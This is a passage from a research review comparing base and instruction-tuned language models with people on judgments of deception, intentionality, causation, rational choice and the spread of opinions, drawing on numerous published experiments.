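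For models released in 2025, the best evidence comes from *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 tuned models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task. The test included 127 questions on faux pas, 111 on lies and 111 on white lies. Most models scored between 80% and 95% in the category that contains these three along with sarcasm and jokes. GPT-5.1's own score may be somewhat too high, because it drafted most of the questions and proposed the answers, which human annotators then checked.

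These scores show that recent models can usually pick out the intended reading of such a story. They are weak evidence about hedging, because each question had four options and the models had to reply with only a letter.

### May a doctor deceive a dying woman?

GPT-4 showed much less hesitation when Almeida and colleagues asked it about the ethics of deception. In one of their vignettes, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday but knows that he has since died in an accident. The doctor wants her to believe that he is fine. The vignette has three versions:

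- The woman would want the truth even if it hurts, but the doctor is busy and can't be bothered to comfort her.
- She will certainly die within the hour, and the doctor wants her to go peacefully.
- She is recovering from a heart attack, and the slightest agitation would kill her. Here the son has only broken his leg, and it is her sister who wants to hide this from her.

The experimenters expected people to call the deception forbidden in the first version, permissible in the second and obligatory in the third. Most people did, in this vignette and in two others with the same structure. GPT-4's average answers correlated at 0.96 with people's across the nine versions. With the three answers coded 0, 1 and 2, the average standard deviation within a version was 0.16 for GPT-4 and 0.53 for people.

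The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the vignettes were built to produce three different answers, so any model that identifies the intended answer will correlate highly with people. GPT-4 also did not reproduce the spread of people's opinions. In all six versions where deception was meant to be forbidden or permissible, GPT-4 gave the expected answer on every run, while between 10% and 40% of people disagreed with that answer in each version.

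However, GPT-4's answers varied from run to run in the three versions where deceiving someone would save her life. Its standard deviation was zero in the other six, where deception was forbidden or merely allowed, so its overall average of 0.16 means that these three averaged about 0.16 × 9 / 3 = 0.48. That is nearly as much variation as people showed on average. GPT-4 was also less likely than people to call the deception obligatory in these three versions.

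Google's Gemini Pro was also less willing than people to call deception obligatory, although it sometimes permitted deception that people clearly rejected. Its average answers correlated with people's at 0.82, and its average standard deviation was 0.30. Almeida and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have steered GPT-4 against deception. Training a chatbot never to deceive its users could easily make it stricter about deception by doctors and sisters too. But a base model might show the same reluctance, since much of what people write about lying condemns it. The wording could also matter, because the option labelled "obligatory" included the claim that deceiving was "morally right" in this situation, and many acts are morally right without being obligatory.

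### Answers that experimenters discard

The comparison above leaves out Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat because too few of their answers were usable. In 73% of its answers, Claude 2.1 wrote long-form text instead of picking an option, and Llama 2 Chat did so every time. Gemini Pro's answers were invalid 33% of the time, while all of GPT-4's were valid.

The evidence doesn't establish that the two models were avoiding a moral question. An essay can end with a clear verdict, and Almeida and colleagues don't report how many of these did. The same models also had trouble with formats elsewhere. On a long questionnaire about moral values, only 25 of Claude 2.1's 100 responses and 47 of Gemini Pro's were valid. The invalid ones contained the wrong number of answers or numbers that weren't on the scale. But Claude 2.1 gave only 12 invalid responses to the harmful version of the chairman story, which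 also required a moral judgment.

The two studies together give another reason not to treat unusable answers as hedging. Llama 2 Chat never gave a usable answer about the doctor, yet it almost always gave a definite answer about what Lisa knew. GPT-4 hedged about Lisa but always picked an option about the doctor. Strachan and colleagues had people read and classify the models' prose, so long answers were still usable, whereas Almeida and colleagues needed answers in a fixed format.

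Discarding answers can also make a model look more decided than it is. Say a model answers the question about the doctor 100 times, picking "permissible" 60 times, picking "forbidden" 7 times, and writing an essay about how hard the question is 33 times. Leaving out the essays raises the rate of "permissible" from 60% to 60 / 67, or about 90%. This could affect Gemini Pro's results, since a third of its answers are missing. A fair comparison of a base model with its tuned version would report separately how often each model says the story leaves the matter open, refuses to judge, or fails to follow the format. Base models will often fail to follow the format, so an experimenter who lumps all three together could conclude that post-training reduces hedging when it has only taught the model to follow the format.

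Midpoint answers are also hard to interpret. Claude 2.1 always gave 3 out of 6 for praising the chairman, and GPT-4 always gave 4 out of 7 for Billy when nobody broke a rule. Either answer could be a considered judgment or a way to avoid giving one. Low variation therefore doesn't rule out hedging, since a model that hedges by always picking the midpoint shows no variation.

### How cautious prose and uniform choices fit together

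The same model can hedge in most of its written answers and still make the same choice nearly every time when it has to choose. Suppose GPT-4, free to answer as it likes, says that Lisa's knowledge is unclear 70% of the time, says "no" 29% of the time and says "yes" 1% of the time. If the experimenter now allows only "no" and "yes", and the model keeps their relative probabilities the same, the share of "no" becomes

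0.29 / (0.29 + 0.01) ≈ 97%.

The experimenter has removed the answer the model usually gave, and almost all the remaining probability was already on one of the other answers. The model's assessment of Lisa hasn't changed. The real data are roughly like this, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often said "unclear" and almost never said "yes".

A model may give the same answer on every run even if the evidence is only moderately one-sided. A person who thinks there is a 65% chance that Lisa didn't know will say "she didn't" whenever they're asked for their best guess, and post-training may teach a model to do the same. The near-certainty is then about which answer to give, and the model could still write that the evidence is weak. This also explains why asking which is "more likely" worked so well with GPT-4. Saying that Lisa probably didn't know doesn't require claiming that the story proves it, so the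 expected answer can also be a cautious one.

Preference training could plausibly strengthen both tendencies, since it can reward careful paragraphs and also concentrate probability on the highest-scoring answer. This is speculative, because no one has asked the same model the same questions in both formats before and after tuning. GPT-4 answered the question about Lisa in prose and the question about the doctor by picking an option, so the two questions differed in both subject and format. An experimenter could separate the effects of subject and format by asking both questions both ways and adding a "can't tell" option to half of the multiple-choice versions.

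### Was it false, misleading, a lie or wrong?

Suppose the doctor tells the dying woman, "I saw your son yesterday and he was well." The statement is true, but the doctor means it to mislead her. On the usual definition, it isn't a lie, because the doctor doesn't believe it is false. Whether it is wrong depends on the version of the story. A model can get any one of these judgments right and the others wrong, so experiments on deception need to test them separately, but many don't.

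Models often struggle to tell that a statement is false if nobody in the story points it out. For *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 conversations containing white lies, with help from GPT-4o. In a typical one, someone turns down an invitation by claiming to have a reservation that evening. The easiest conversations reveal that there is no reservation, harder ones reveal only that the speaker has no firm plans, and the hardest reveal only the speaker's reason for lying. When asked whether the statement was true, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 79% on the easiest conversations, 52% on the harder ones and 35% on the hardest. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 79% to 61%.

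Liu and colleagues also asked why the speaker had said it, which is closer to asking whether the speaker meant to mislead. Even the best models answered both questions correctly for fewer than half of the conversations. Twelve people who answered a sample of 15 question sets scored above 85% on every kind of question. Models trained to reason at length weren't consistently better than ordinary chat models.

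The answer format also affected scores here. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but its score fell to between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method, when it had to write its own explanation. GPT-4o's fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the options had guided the models. That is probably right, but their scoring may exaggerate the drop, because it matched each written answer to the closest option on the list. If a model hedged by mentioning two possible motives, its answer could easily be matched to the wrong one.

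These results look much worse than those in *CogToM*, where most models scored above 80% in the category that includes lies and white lies. GPT-4 also did better than people on Strachan and colleagues' short stories, which included cases of misdirection. The most likely reason for the gap is that the short stories usually state what the character wants or knows, whereas Liu and colleagues' conversations have about 33 turns and no narration. A model may be able to recognize a white lie but fail to track who has heard what in a long conversation.

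It is harder to find out whether models and people agree on what counts as a lie. *TactfulToM* includes questions about whether a statement was true and why someone made it, but the experimenters supplied the label "white lie". Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, had models fill in a field called "is_lying", but told them to count any deliberate misrepresentation of one's thoughts, feelings or intentions as lying. The doctor's true but misleading remark would qualify under those instructions, though few people would call it a lie. To compare models' and people's concepts of lying, an experimenter would need to ask both groups whether the doctor lied, without defining "lie" for either.

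### Factual accuracy as a stand-in for honesty

Velutharambath and colleagues mainly tested judgments of intent, and their results suggest that tuned models often judge honesty by checking the facts. People wrote short arguments for claims that they did or didn't believe, such as that camels store water in their humps. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. The experimenters asked four tuned models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini) whether each writer was being deceptive. The prompt said that writers may hold false beliefs and that intention matters more than accuracy.

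With a simple prompt, the models called most of the arguments truthful. Velutharambath and colleagues analysed the reasons Mistral gave for its mistakes and found that it often cited factual accuracy. For example, it judged one deceptive author truthful because the text was correct about camels' humps. When it wrongly called an honest author deceptive, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. Mistral was also an unreliable fact-checker. It said one text accurately explained how camels store water in their humps, but humps store fat.

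The low scores alone don't show that the models misunderstand deception. The experimenters found no reliable linguistic sign of it in these arguments, so a careful human reader might do no better than chance. The models' stated reasons are more informative, although a model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced it. These reasons suggest that when a text gives no evidence of what its author believed, the models may judge it by whether it sounds true. In a similar case, GPT-4 said it couldn't tell what Lisa knew, but here the models had to answer "true" or "false".

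Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that training models to be aligned and helpful contributes to this bias towards "truthful". They didn't test any base models, and some of their results point to other causes. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step reversed the bias, so that they called more texts deceptive, but it had much less effect on the larger models. BERT, an older language model without chat training, did badly on some of the same texts. The researchers suggested that it might have learned to associate plausible language with honesty during its initial training on large amounts of text. If so, a base model could have the same bias before any post-training.

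### What is known about base models

The existing comparisons with base models concern whether a model understands why someone said something untrue. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) compared base and instruction-tuned models with children aged seven to ten on the Strange Stories test, which asks why characters say things they don't literally mean. The base models scored below the children on most items, though nearly all did better than the children on the hardest ones. Several large tuned models matched or beat the children throughout, but tuning may only have made the questions easier to follow. Because the study scored answers for correctness, a tuned model that says "it is unclear" can lose the same point as a base model that rambles.

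Hu and colleagues tested models on deceit in their study of indirect language. In one item, Henry switches off the television and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in, then tells her that he has been reading. The model has to choose why he said this. The only base model they tested was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 117 million parameters and did no better than chance. Two small tuned models also failed, so size alone could explain GPT-2's failure. Hu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effects of different kinds of training.

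A model might refuse to tell white lies without condemning people who tell them, as some people do. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) gave models a polite-speech task and estimated how much weight their answers put on being informative and on being kind. Researchers could give a matched pair both this task and the vignettes about the doctor to see whether training a model to be honest also makes it judge other people's deceptions more harshly.

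## Do tuned models answer as people should judge, or as they do?

A chatbot trained never to deceive its users might judge other people's white lies more harshly than most people do. Whether that would make it more normative depends on what "normative" means. It would give more weight to the rule against lying, but its verdicts could be further from the ones people endorse, since many people approve of an occasional kind lie.

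A judgment can be more normative in at least three senses. It can be closer to a *formal standard*, such as probability theory. It can be closer to what people *endorse*, whether or not they follow it themselves. Or it can be more *moralised*, meaning that moral rules affect it more, even when the question isn't about morality.

Standards for how people should judge can conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The standard game-theoretic answer for a single round is therefore to defect, although many people would think better of a player who cooperated. Similarly, saying that only Billy broke the horse is the more moralised answer, but if every necessary event counts as a cause, Suzy caused it too.

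If a tuned model shows a larger side-effect effect than people do, moral considerations influence its judgments of intention more than they influence people's. Whether its judgments are also further from the correct answer depends partly on whether the effect is a mistake.

### Is the side-effect effect a mistake?

In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues that morality is part of how people understand intentional action, not something that interferes with a purely factual concept of it. On his view, people understand what someone did by comparing it with what might have happened instead, and morality helps determine which alternatives seem worth considering.

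He works this out for the related idea of being "in favour" of an outcome. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attitudes run from −10 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for), with the chairman's indifference at 0. We expect a decent person to be mildly for helping the environment, say at 3, and mildly against harming it, at −3. If someone counts as in favour of an outcome when their attitude is at least 3 points above this default, the threshold is 6 for helping and 0 for harming. The chairman's indifference is then well below the threshold for helping but just meets the one for harming. In experiments with a similar character, people disagreed that the character was in favour of a good side effect and were near the midpoint about a bad one.

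This account doesn't involve blame. The moral judgment is about what attitude to expect from anyone, and people can make it before they consider what the chairman did. The account also fits the finding that people tend to call a harmful side effect unintentional if the agent deeply regrets it, since regret moves his attitude down the scale.

On the opposing view, the concept of intentional action is not a moral one, and something distorts how people apply it. In one version, people want to blame the chairman and then look for grounds to do so. In another, they don't think he harmed the environment intentionally, but they avoid denying it because that would sound like an excuse.

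Knobe has evidence against both. Liane Young and colleagues gave the chairman story to patients with brain damage that greatly reduces emotional responses, and all of them said that he harmed the environment intentionally. A desire to blame also can't easily explain people's answers to stories in which someone breaks a rule and the outcome is good. Suppose the shortage stops the receptionist from stabbing someone with a pen. In experiments of this kind, people still pick out the rule-breaker as the cause, although there is nothing to blame him for. As for excuses, people are more willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits than that he helped it "in order to" increase profits, even though denying the first statement wouldn't excuse him.

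Defenders of the distortion view can reply, as Alicke has argued, that a desire to blame needn't be emotional, so the evidence from the patients doesn't refute their view. Evidence about the order of people's judgments is also inconclusive. Knobe cites evidence that people judge intention before blame, but Ngo and colleagues' data fitted the opposite order better.

Their best reply is about the question itself. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) reports that the effect seems to go away when people are given the option of "knowingly", although Knobe says that nobody has found an interfering factor whose removal does this. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski had earlier found no difference when they offered people another alternative, that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally but was responsible for it. The two results are compatible if people want to say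 that he *knew*, and use "intentionally" when they have no better word. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) goes further, arguing from four experiments that people interpret the questions about harming and helping in fundamentally different ways. This is probably the most serious challenge to Knobe's view, although it would also have to explain the results for "in order to".

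Quillien and German's *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’* takes one of the positions in between. It proposes that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. If the chairman had cared about the environment as he should have, he would have stopped the harmful program, so the harm depended on his attitude. The helpful program would have gone ahead whether or not he cared. On this account, morality affects which alternative attitude people imagine, but the definition contains no moral terms.

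The dispute matters most when a model's intentionality ratings for harm and help differ little. On the distortion view, a model that rates both as equally intentional has avoided a human error, while on Knobe's view it has not learned the concept. A gap twice as large as people's, like that of the tuned Gemma-2-27B, is hard to defend on either view, because it either amplifies a human error or departs from the usage that sets the standard.

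On Knobe's account, tuning might widen the gap by teaching a model to expect more concern for the environment. The two thresholds would then move apart, so the model should rate harm as more intentional and help as less intentional. Gemma-2-27B changed in this way, but the other five models rated help as more intentional after tuning, so a change in moral expectations can't be the whole explanation.

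### Base models predict repeated games better

The largest comparison of matched pairs is about people's choices in games. Shapira and colleagues used 120 pairs from 23 model families to predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of repeated game:

- In *bargaining*, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In *persuasion*, a seller describes a product to a buyer, who decides whether to trust the description, over 20 rounds.
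- In *negotiation*, a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price.
- In *repeated matrix games*, two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game in which they want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The people were playing against language models, although nobody confirmed this to them. For each decision, the experimenters gave a model the rules and history of the game, then recorded the probability it gave to each permitted choice. They correlated these probabilities with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They also tested the models on games played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

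| Setting | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The experimenters excluded about half of the 480 possible comparisons from the repeated games, either because a model put too little probability on the permitted choices or because both models predicted people poorly. Base models still predicted people better in most comparisons when the experimenters changed the cut-offs for exclusion.

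Flat probabilities don't raise a correlation, so they can't explain the base models' wins. But correlation does penalise a model whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, because those probabilities don't separate a likely choice from a very likely one. This may explain some of the base models' lead in repeated games, but it can't easily explain why they lost on one-shot games and lotteries.

Prompt format explains only part of the result. In the main comparison, where base models received plain text and tuned models received their chat template, base models won by 9.7 to 1. They still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template.

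The experimenters also varied the wording in bargaining and negotiation, where base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions. Explicitly asking for a prediction of what a human would do didn't help the tuned models, which might otherwise do badly by giving their own preferred choice. Base models won that version 105 to 3.

In the first round, tuned models won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively. Of the first-round results, only the one for bargaining is clearly better than chance, so it is safer to conclude that base models have no advantage before the players have a history.

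### Norms or history?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning gives models a normative bias. They think this bias helps models predict people's choices in one-shot games and lotteries, because those choices are closer to normative theory, and hurts in repeated games, because people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. As evidence, they compared choices in the one-shot games with the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. People's choices had a 0.62 correlation with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'.

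This explanation uses "normative" for both what raters approve of and what meets a formal standard. Shapira and colleagues say that preference training favours the cooperative and fair answers that raters approve of, but the Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. They found that tuned models are closer to a formal standard in one-shot games. They didn't measure what raters would approve of in the repeated games, and the win counts don't show whether tuned models erred by expecting too much fairness.

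A simpler explanation is that base models are better at continuing a record. By the eighth round of a bargaining game, the prompt contains many of a player's earlier decisions. If she has refused low offers, a base model, trained only to continue text, may predict that she will refuse them again. If tuning weakens this ability, tuned models will predict less accurately than base models from the second round on, whether or not people behave well. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history among the open questions. One could test this explanation on players who were consistently fair and cooperative. If base models predicted them better too, a bias towards approved behaviour wouldn't be the reason.

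It is therefore unclear whether base or tuned models should better predict people's answers to vignettes. A vignette has no earlier rounds, like a one-shot game, which should favour tuned models. But if the side-effect effect departs from a formal standard, the chairman story resembles a repeated game in that respect, which should favour base models. The lottery results suggest that the lack of history matters more, because tuned models predicted people's choices better even though people often depart from the formal standard when they gamble.

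Predicting a choice is also a different task from attributing an intention. A model can expect a player to retaliate without judging whether retaliation is right or whether the other player meant to provoke it. The ratio of 213 to 22 doesn't carry over to vignettes, but two points do: a tuned model can be worse than its base model at representing people even when the prompt asks it to predict them, and this depends heavily on the task.

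### Models that expect people to be rational

Other research finds that tuned models overestimate how closely people follow formal standards. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who maximises expected value will take it, but many people would prefer the certain $5. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five tuned models to predict people's choices in thousands of problems like this.

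When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what people do.

However, the extra rationality appeared when the models reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.28 with expected value, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems. A model that reasons step by step may simply calculate the expected values and report the better option. Reasoning also raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, so a model can become more rational and more human at the same time. For Llama-3-70B, this correlation rose from 0.53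 to 0.62, but its mean squared error also rose, from 0.11 to 0.16. With reasoning, it gave an all-or-nothing prediction where people were divided.

The same models did much better at inferring preferences from choices. In this task, someone picks one set of sweets over others, and an observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the chooser likes a particular sweet. Choosing a sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when there was no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. This seems to be because people also assume that others choose rationally when they interpret their behaviour. When the items were electric shocks, people's judgments followed models of rational choice less closely, and GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to that of the best rational model (0.74).

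Judging whether the chairman acted intentionally also requires inferring a person's state of mind from their actions. So a model that is too optimistic about how people gamble could still attribute intentions much as people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that preference training may align models with what people expect of each other, while instruction tuning may align them with how people behave. They tested no base models, so this remains a hypothesis.

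Later studies also find that models are often more rational than people, but not on every kind of task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' decisions generally fit expected utility theory. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that in business experiments, models' decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's, but showed some of the same biases, such as overreacting to changes in demand when conditions were stable and underreacting when they weren't. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models were more human-like in tasks about preferences, while large advanced models were often rational in tasks about beliefs. Judging whether someone acted intentionally doesn't clearly belong to either category, because it is a question of belief whose correct answer is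 disputed.

### Two possible causes of one effect

The formal standard for causal judgments is clearer when the question is how probable a cause is. Suppose high urbanisation and low interest in religion can each produce high social mobility. Learning that a society has high mobility makes both causes more likely. If you then learn that interest in religion is low, that already accounts for the mobility, so you should become less confident that the society is highly urbanised. Psychologists call this *explaining away*.

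To see how large the effect should be, let *m* be the strength of each cause, *b* the probability that something else produces the effect, and *n* the number of the two causes that are present. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* uses a formula that, for two equally strong causes, comes to

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ.

With *m* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, the probability of high mobility is 10% with neither cause, 82% with one and 96.4% with both. Suppose also that the causes are independent and each is present half the time. If mobility is high, the probability that the society is urbanised is

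- 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) ≈ 89% if the other cause is absent
- 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) ≈ 54% if the other cause is present.

The presence of the other cause therefore lowers the probability by 35 percentage points. In an experiment with 48 students, the drop was only about 10 points. The students also judged one cause more likely when the other was present, even before they knew anything about the effect, which contradicts the assumption that the causes are independent.

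In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four tuned models the same tasks. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, meaning it treated the presence of one cause as evidence against the other, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro made the opposite inference, treating one cause as evidence for the other. To test how consistent each set of answers was with probability theory, the experimenters fitted a formal model to it, choosing the causal strengths that best reproduced the answers. The correlation between the answers and the best fit was 0.78 for people. It was higher for Claude 3 Opus (0.89) and GPT-4o (0.88), and lower for GPT-3.5 (0.73) and Gemini-Pro (0.67).

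*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most explained away more strongly than people did and treated the causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers even when the experimenters replaced the causes with meaningless strings of letters or added irrelevant sentences.

This doesn't prove that people reasoned badly, because the tasks don't specify how strong the causes are or how often something else produces the effect. If the students assumed weaker causes and more background influences, such as *m* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, the same calculation gives 64% and 55%, a drop of 9 points, which is close to what they said. The fitted models suggest that people did allow more for unmentioned causes than most language models did. In a real society that would be sensible, and the instructions didn't rule it out. The students' failure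 to treat the causes as independent is harder to excuse.

These experiments also don't show what tuning does. All four models in the first study were tuned, but some were closer to the formal answer than people were and others were further from it, so tuning alone doesn't bring a model closer to the formal answer.

Estimating whether a cause was present also differs from judging which event caused an outcome. GPT-4 rated Billy as more of a cause if he had broken a rule, even when Suzy's arrival was enough to set off the motion detector. A model could make that moralised judgment and still correctly estimate how likely it is that a cause was present.

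### Is a less biased model a better judge?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove human biases from models. For example, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally effective. They point out that a doctor may choose one description over the other because of the available alternatives, so the wording can tell the patient something useful.

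That is a good reason to pay attention to how a doctor describes a treatment, but a weaker reason to want a model to rank the two treatments differently when it is given both figures, because the wording then adds no information. People who know the two figures are equivalent would probably want consistent advice.

Their second argument applies more directly to vignettes. Correcting a bias requires deciding what the right answer is, and consistency alone often doesn't settle that. A developer could remove the side-effect effect by training a model to rate harmful side effects as no more intentional than helpful ones, or helpful ones as just as intentional as harmful ones. The first model would rate the chairman's harm to the environment as unintentional, and the second would rate his help to the environment as intentional, which most people reject. Tuned Mistral-7B has a smaller gap than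 people mainly because it rates helpful side effects as more intentional than people do.

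## Do tuned models still reflect how far people disagree?

A model can match people's average judgment without reflecting how far they disagree. Suppose half of a group rate the chairman's blame at 2 out of 6 and the other half at 6. A model that answers 4 on every run matches the average exactly, even though nobody gave that rating. A model that predicts people's choices well can also misrepresent their disagreement. Shapira and colleagues scored models by correlation, which can be high even if a model greatly exaggerates every majority.

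On many contested questions, tuned models' answers vary much less than people's. Comparisons with base models suggest that post-training contributes to this, but the clearest comparisons concern survey opinions and random choices, not judgments of intention, cause or blame. The base models in these comparisons also represent human disagreement poorly, because their answers often vary in ways that have little to do with how people differ.

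### What counts as spread

Spread within one prompt, spread across prompts and a match to particular groups need separate measurements. Suppose 60% of people say that Billy caused the horse to break. A model that answers "yes" on 60% of runs of the same prompt reproduces that split directly. Another model might always pick the first option, so its answers look divided only when the options are shuffled. A third might answer on behalf of 100 imaginary people, giving "yes" for all 60 who are over 40 and "no" for all 40 who are younger. Its total matches the human split, but if age makes no difference to how people judge Billy, it misrepresents both age groups.

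One objection to comparing a single model with a crowd is that a person who answered the same question a hundred times would repeat themselves too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compared models' and people's answers to dilemmas about allocating kidneys, defends the comparison on practical grounds. It argues that where users query a single system repeatedly, what matters is whether its answers match the distribution of human judgments.

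### The "correct answer" effect

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* calls this loss of variation the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered as if a contested question had a right answer. The paper reports running 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, on the text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs per study at a temperature of 1. Six of the studies could not be analysed as planned because at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a key question. Given a choice between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50 in cash, the model took the kiss in all 520 runs, while people split almost evenly.

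The chairman story was one of the six. GPT-3.5 always gave the chairman the maximum blame for the harm. That was also the most common answer among 4,000 people, but only 49% of them chose it, while 24% chose the next rating down and the rest chose lower ratings.

Some of these uniform answers reflected the order of the options rather than a judgment. When the experimenters reversed the order, six of the nine uniform answers they checked held up on at least 90% of runs. GPT-3.5 still gave the chairman the maximum blame on 94% of runs. But for the helpful version of the story, it went from giving him the highest praise on 99% of runs to giving him none on 96%, so its praise is no evidence that it judged him by what happened to the environment. Its answer about its own politics also flipped, from "strongly conservative" on nearly every run with one order to "strongly liberal" with the other.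 It picked the last option both times.

Wording can also have too little effect. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models matched people's ratings on 30 moral scenarios, but their ratings barely changed when the meaning changed slightly. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral. So the spread in a model's ratings across prompts is evidence of human disagreement only if the changes in wording that affect its ratings would also affect people's.

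Other models' answers also vary less than people's on some tasks. Almeida and colleagues tested four chatbots, and in their experiment on Billy, Suzy and broken rules, the models' ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, compared with about 2.0 for people's. When the experimenters showed GPT-4 both a good and a bad outcome and asked how likely an accident had been, it answered 50% on all 99 valid runs. But the models varied nearly as much as people when judging whether someone had broken a rule (1.36 against 1.58), and GPT-4 varied more than people when judging whether someone had validly consented.

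These figures also depend on temperature. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 because it gave nearly identical answers at the default of 1, so an ordinary user would probably have seen even less variation.

### Survey opinions before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's probabilities for the answers and the public's response distribution using the *Wasserstein distance*. This distance depends on how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone surveyed answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step away, and a model that puts it all on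 "not at all" is three steps away. They converted the distance into a score on which 1 is a perfect match.

Tuned OpenAI models scored lower than base ones. In the comparison with political moderates, for example, the base model davinci scored 0.792 and the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even on questions that divided the public. Its answers came closest to the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%. An analyst who looked only at the top answer would conclude that the model represented Democrats well, although many Democrats disagreed with that answer.

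Two results suggest that this isn't a simple loss of accuracy. The base version of ada, OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model, scored highest for moderates, at 0.822, probably because it spread its probability across the answers rather than because it understood American opinion best. The effect of tuning also varied by company. A tuned model from AI21 Labs scored 0.804, slightly below the 0.810 of the earlier model it resembles. Santurkar and colleagues classed that earlier model as a base model but warned that it might have had some tuning too.

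A later experiment shows the first problem clearly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. They told each model which group to answer for, such as people living in the South, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers, where a lower distance means a closer match.

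| | Pew questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| People, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.383 |

The chat model's answers were much further from people's than its base model's were. But the base model did barely better than a rule that gives every answer the same share, and telling it a group's level of education didn't shift its answers the way education shifts people's. It came closer than the chat model mostly because it didn't strongly favor any one answer. Larger base models did better (0.138 for Llama-3-70B on the Pew questions), so a base model can capture something of how opinion divides, though this one showed little sign of doing so.

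The chat model's result may also exaggerate how badly it represents people. Suh and colleagues found that it put high probability on one particular option letter, such as "A", which could reflect a bias toward the letter itself more than an opinion. They also read its answer from the first token, and Wang and colleagues found that this model's first token often doesn't match the answer it goes on to write.

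### Models that can't flip a coin

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested models on a task that didn't involve opinions. They told models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30%, and ran each prompt 200 times. GPT-4o chose "A" every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to "B", so it was using the percentages, but only to pick the more likely option. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of runs.

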